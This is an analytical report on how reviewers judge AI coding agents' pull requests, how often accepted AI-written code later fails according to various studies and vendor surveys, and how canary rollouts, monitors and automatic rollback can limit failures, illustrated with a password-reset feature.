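*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers about changes that had already passed continuous integration. For every type of change, they were less willing to accept AI-written ones without further explanation. The drop was largest for refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does. For that type, 146 respondents rated the AI-written change lower and 21 rated it higher. Overall, 61.1% of respondents said they required more evidence for AI-written changes.

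People may take less care than they say they intend to. Both findings may also be right, since judging a single revision in an experiment leaves little room for the steps that reviewers mention, such as running the code or asking its author a question. Either way, a company shouldn't assume that labeling a pull request "written by AI" will make its reviewers find more faults.

### What merges and rejections reveal

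Real pull requests suggest that reviewers are often less strict than they say. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers had merged 73.5% of the agents' refactoring changes, the category that survey respondents distrusted most. Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from Pylint, a linter, though they often removed old ones too. Some introduced findings from Bandit, a security scanner, and maintainers merged them without visible discussion of security. Scanner findings aren't always real weaknesses, and reviewers may have considered these without writing anything down.

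*AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) found a similar pattern in changes to build files, which contain the instructions for assembling a program. Maintainers frequently merged agents' changes with few edits, and in several cases praised them. The study describes this as a sign of trust, but also reports that some of the changes introduced maintenance problems.

Many pull requests get no human review, according to research that Rahman and colleagues summarize. When people did get involved, they often guided the agent instead of inspecting the code independently. Another study they cite, of 278,790 review conversations, found that AI-written code went through more rounds of human review than human-written code. The two results are compatible if projects accept some changes without review and discuss others at length. They also fit Chen and Stratton's finding that the time from submission to merging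 rose by 49% after companies introduced agents.

In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), pull requests that contained test code had about half the odds of being merged compared with those that didn't (an odds ratio of 0.51). For example, if maintainers merged 60% of the requests without tests, they would merge about 43% of otherwise similar requests with tests. The study suggests that the agents' tests may be noisy or unconvincing. Changes with tests might also be more ambitious, which would give reviewers more to object to.

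A closed pull request is also a poor measure of whether code works, because maintainers may close correct code for other reasons. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined changes that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made contributions. Some had real faults, such as a failed build or an incorrect fix. Others broke a project's policy on AI or looked machine-written to the maintainer. But maintainers closed most of the requests without comment or review. They may have been tired of such requests, followed a policy of not replying, or discussed the matter in private.

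### How to spend half an hour of review

Reviewers can't read everything agents write, so what they read first matters. For the password reset, the reviewer should read the rule for links and the six conditions before the code. A reviewer who doesn't know that the 30 minutes run from the user's request has no reason to object to code that starts counting when the email arrives.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five Python functions and tested whether AI reviewers could find them. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much the reviewer needed to know about the rules of the field. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five attempts, Claude objected that the function assumed sorted data but judged the calculation correct. Five functions is a very small sample, and human reviewers may behave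 differently, but they also can't recognize a violation of a rule they don't know.

Next, the reviewer should look at the evidence for each condition: the command, its output and the commit on which it ran. If an end-to-end test on the current commit received an email in a real mailbox, the reviewer has little to gain from studying the mail function line by line. It's more useful to ask what the test left out. The rest of the half hour can then go to the parts that no automatic check reached:

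| Part of the reset | Evidence so far | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | A clock test at 29 and 31 minutes | Confirms that the test starts its clock at the request |
| Single use | A browser test that uses a link twice in a row | Reads how the code handles two uses at the same moment |
| Link generator | None, because a test can't prove that links are unpredictable | Reads all of it |
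| Existing table that stores the links | None | Looks for other code that changes or empties it |
| Edits to the sign-up page | None, and no condition mentions sign-up | Asks why the agent made them |

The row about the existing table requires the reviewer to look outside the diff, where they could find the old job that deletes every link after five minutes. The last row checks scope, which FrontierCode partly automates by limiting which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may change. A harness could do the same.

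Singh and colleagues' result is also a good reason to keep changes small. The agent could submit the link-validation function separately from the page and the email, so that the reviewer can concentrate on the riskiest 40 lines. Rahman and colleagues' respondents also looked for limited size when deciding whether to trust an AI-written change.

Reviewers should record whether a change meets its specification separately from whether the team wants to maintain the code. An agent that receives only "changes requested" may rewrite working code when the reviewer objected only to a variable's name. Separate verdicts also let the company count how often broken code passes its tests, which it can't learn from the number of rejections alone.

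## How often accepted code fails after release

After the company releases the password reset, users will quickly find some faults, such as links that expire before the email arrives. Other faults may stay hidden for months. For example, nobody may notice that a used link still works, because few users would ever try one again.

A good study of these failures would follow thousands of accepted changes, some written by agents and some by people, for about a year and trace each failure to the change that caused it. It would compare agents' changes with people's changes of similar size and risk, because a 600-line change to a login system is more likely to cause trouble than a spelling correction, whoever wrote it. No available study does all of this. Researchers instead count signs of failure that are easier to find in the records, such as later bug fixes, outages and reverts (changes that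 undo an earlier change).

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the instruction, and about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work.

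The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Yet reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, and developers who had just merged an AI-authored change were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but a flat revert rate can hide a growing number of failures. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month and reverts 2% of them, or 20. If it then merges 3,000 and still reverts 2%, its users are exposed to 60 faulty changes a month. At the company in the study, AI use raised pull requests per developer to an estimated 1.8 times their earlier level and reverts per developer to an estimated 1.4 times. The revert rate therefore fell by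 about a fifth, even though the number of reverts per developer grew.

Revert counts also exclude faults that engineers fix without undoing the whole change. If reset links expired after 30 seconds, an engineer would probably correct one number rather than remove the feature, and the change would be recorded as a bug fix. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, more than any other kind the researchers reported, but they couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. Neither count includes faults that nobody has noticed, which may be more common when people read less of the code.

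One smaller result seems to favor AI. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) cites a study of one team in which the share of changes that failed fell from 14.3% to 8.7% after the team adopted AI. The study covered only 42 changes, so if half of them came before adoption, the improvement is about one fewer failure.

### Reverts in open-source projects

Public projects allow a direct comparison between agents and people. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 merged pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 for 90 days each:

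| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by a statistically significant amount, and in opposite directions. So an average for "AI-written code" could depend mostly on which agent contributed the most pull requests.

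The revert rates are questionable. Kraishan took the file that each pull request changed most and flagged later commits to that file whose messages looked like reverts. This method would also catch reverts of other people's changes to the same file. The comparison between human and Codex pull requests is questionable too, because the human ones came from 810 projects and at least 45% of the Codex ones came from other projects, where reverts may be rarer.

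*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) followed code changes through review and into production. AI-generated changes were reverted about 0.9 times as often as human ones, but they had about 1.3 times as many build failures and findings from sanitizers, tools that detect errors such as misuse of memory while a program runs. The gap between the two groups' use of computing resources in production also widened, a problem that may never lead anyone to revert a change.

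### Bug fixes after the merge

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, came closer to tracing faults to their source. For each merged pull request, they looked for fixes made in the same repository within 30 days that edited at least one of the same files. A language model then compared each pair and kept those in which it judged that the later change repaired something the earlier one had introduced. A researcher checked 60 of the kept pairs and found that 54 were correct.

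| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| Followed by a possible fix | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| Followed by a confirmed fix | 3.68% | 2.34% |

Agents had about 13 more confirmed fixes per 1,000 merges in the raw comparison. Within the same repositories, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% range of 1.10 to 2.39. Half of the fixes came within a week. The researchers didn't match the changes for size in this comparison, so the difference may be due to agents having had different work. Both rates are minimums, because the search misses fixes that came after 30 days or edited only other files.

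*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) suggests the opposite. It examined who had last changed the file before each of more than 60 million bug fixes. Agents had made that change less often than their share of all commits would predict. However, the comparison covered only fixes made by people. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, the agent that wrote the faulty change also made 69.6% of the confirmed fixes. Excluding agents' fixes to their own code could make that code look more reliable than it is.

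*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines in 182 repositories for about a year. Later commits changed or deleted agents' lines at about the same rate as people's. But bug fixes and other corrections affected agents' lines at a 49% higher rate (95% range 5% to 112%). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. A bug fix can change a line that was never faulty, so these percentages are not defect rates.

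In projects that merged more pull requests without review, lines written by agents tended to change sooner relative to lines written by people. This could mean that review catches faults, but the measure includes all changes, not only fixes, and projects that skip review may differ in other ways.

It is hard to tell why code was later changed, and the result can depend on the method of analysis. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analyzed the same 854,139 lines in many reasonable ways. When they counted each line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses showed that later commits changed Devin's code sooner than human code. But a single commit can delete a folder of 3,000 lines, and those deletions are not independent. When the researchers accounted for such links between lines in the same project, only three of the 22 analyses still showed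 a difference, no more than chance would produce.

They also had language models sort the later changes by purpose. After correcting for the models' mistakes, they found that about 24% of the changes repaired defects, both for agents' code and for people's. When they applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the result on corrections depended on how they classified the changes. The 49% figure therefore needs confirmation, but this doesn't refute Xia and Miller, who studied different projects and whose classifier agreed closely with a person on 100 commits.

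### What the vendors report

Companies that sell monitoring and debugging tools report much more alarming numbers. In July and August 2026, the debugging company Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies that develop mission-critical software. 81% said their organization had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*).

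This is a share of organizations, not of changes. Suppose each organization releases 10,000 AI-assisted changes in six months, and each change has an independent one-in-6,000 chance of causing an incident. The share with at least one incident would be

1 − (1 − 1/6,000)^10,000 ≈ 81%

The survey counts an organization with 50 incidents the same as an organization with one, so its results are compatible with either a very low or a high failure rate per change. The figure also has no comparison with human-written code, and it depends on the leaders' judgment of what counts as "linked to" AI.

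According to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*, a New Relic study found that AI-generated code introduces nearly twice as many critical runtime issues as "peer-reviewed human-authored code". New Relic sells software for monitoring live systems, and the leaders it surveyed almost unanimously supported such monitoring. The article doesn't give the sample size or the wording of the questions, so it's unclear whether anyone counted the issues or the leaders estimated them.

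Even an accurate count might not show that AI writes worse code, because the difference could come from a lack of review. Most teams in the study said they often released AI-generated code without checking it line by line, while the human code in the comparison had gone through peer review.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, summarizes findings from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work. Faros used data that its customers' tools recorded automatically for 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. By May 2026, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than the developers' productivity. These are measurements, so they deserve more weight than the surveys. But a rise across whole teams doesn't show which code changes caused the incidents, and the teams' software, staff and reporting habits may also have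 changed over the same period.

### The Amazon outages

Individual incidents can be traced in more detail, but people may disagree about the cause. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages affecting its online store. The newspaper said an internal briefing note listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors.

Amazon disputed this account. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved code written by AI. In that one incident, it said, an engineer had followed bad advice the tool took from an outdated internal document. Amazon has the records needed to settle the matter, but it also sells AI tools and so has a commercial reason to defend them.

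If Amazon is right, the incident with the bad advice wouldn't appear in any count of failures in AI-written code, even though AI contributed to it. Either way, calculating a failure rate from a few outages would also require knowing how many changes caused no trouble.

A large company could work out from its own records how often accepted code fails after release. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes an unnamed company whose engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day and which traces some outages to the change responsible. If the company also recorded whether an agent or a person wrote each change, it could compare outages per 1,000 changes for similar changes by agents and by people.

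### Why the numbers don't agree

Studies have measured different failure rates. Kraishan found that 11.5% of people's pull requests were followed by a revert within 90 days, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 2.34% were followed by a confirmed fix within 30 days. Both used versions of the same public dataset. Kraishan's longer period explains some of the difference, and the study's broad definition of a revert probably explains much of the rest.

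Agents may cause somewhat more small bugs but no more of the serious faults that lead people to revert a change. That would fit the C++ study, the flat revert rate at He and colleagues' company and the additional fixes in open-source projects. It doesn't explain the rise in incidents per pull request that Faros AI reports. Most of the open-source data comes from agents released in 2025, so today's agents may fail at different rates.

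### Releasing to a few users first

A company that can't predict whether a change will fail can still limit how many people a failure affects. In a gradual rollout, also called canary deployment, a small share of users gets the new version while everyone else keeps the old one. The company compares the two and increases the share in steps, perhaps from 1% to 10%, 50% and 100%. The company in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* uses canary deployment as well as tests and code review. It used to ban all changes during periods such as the holiday season, but has moved toward managing their risk instead.

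To compare the versions, the company needs monitors, automatic measurements of the live product. General ones, such as the number of server errors, would miss a stub that reports success and sends no email. The six conditions for the password reset suggest better ones:

| Condition | What to monitor | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| C1: the email arrives | Share of requests from registered addresses that end in a login with the new password | About the same as in the old version |
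| C2: the link sets a new password | Share of valid new passwords that the site accepts from unused, unexpired links | Close to 100% |
| C3: only the new password works | Logins with the old password by a test account after a reset | None |
| C4: the link works once | Links that have set more than one password | None |
| C5: the link expires | Passwords set more than 30 minutes after the request | None |
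| C6: addresses stay private | Differences in the site's responses to registered and unregistered test addresses | None |

The monitor for C1 covers the path from the request to the login, so it would detect the stub, the 30-second links and the old job that deletes links every five minutes. It should count only logins with the new password. Otherwise, users who then remember their old password would make a broken reset look better than it is.

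A monitor also mustn't rely on the code it is checking. The faulty version of `markLinkUsed` never saves the time of use to the database, so a monitor that looked for links with two recorded uses would find nothing. The monitor for C4 should count password changes in a separate log that records which link was used for each one. The log should identify each link by a number that can't be used to open the link.

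### How many users it takes to detect a 1% failure

Suppose a fault affects 1% of reset requests, and each failure triggers a monitor that otherwise stays at zero. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent requests is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the rollout needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

or 299 requests. About three of those users would experience the failure.

The monitor for C1 needs far more requests because many resets end without a login even when everything works. Some people give up, and others remember their old password. Suppose 80% of requests end in a login with the old version and 79% with the new one. To allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the fault, each version needs roughly

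n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

requests, where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. With 0.80 and 0.79, this gives about 35,300 for each version.

Most users don't reset their password in a given week, so the number of users must be even larger. Suppose a site has a million users, 1% of them request a reset each week, and 1% get the new version. The new version would handle 100 requests a week, reaching 299 in three weeks and 35,300 in nearly seven years. With the new version on half the site, each version would get 5,000 requests a week and reach 35,300 in about seven weeks.

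Large faults are much easier to detect. If links expired after 30 seconds, perhaps only 10% of requests would end in a login. The company could stop the rollout if three or fewer of the first ten requests succeeded. This rule would catch the fault about 99% of the time and stop a working version less than once in 1,000 rollouts. A 1% rollout can therefore catch a broken feature early, but it provides little evidence of whether the feature is slightly worse than before.

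### Automatic rollback

When a monitored measurement crosses its limit, the harness or the release system can return users to the old version without waiting for an engineer. Any link that sets two passwords should trigger this immediately, because no link should ever do that. The share of requests that end in a login needs a more cautious limit to avoid frequent false alarms. If each hour's new data is tested separately with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there will be at least one on 71% of days (1 − 0.95²⁴).

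The company also has to test the rollback. If the new version stores its links in a new table that the old version doesn't read, people who haven't yet opened their email will have a dead link. The old version should either read both tables or offer those users a new link. A rollback also can't undo every harm. If the site has already revealed who has an account, restoring the old version stops further leaks but doesn't make that information private again.

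Sending users back to an old version may also leave no revert in the code's history, so a study that counts reverts would miss the failure. For each rollback, the company should record the commit, who or what wrote it, the condition that failed and the number of users affected. With these records and a count of all its releases, the company could calculate its own failure rates for agents' and people's changes.
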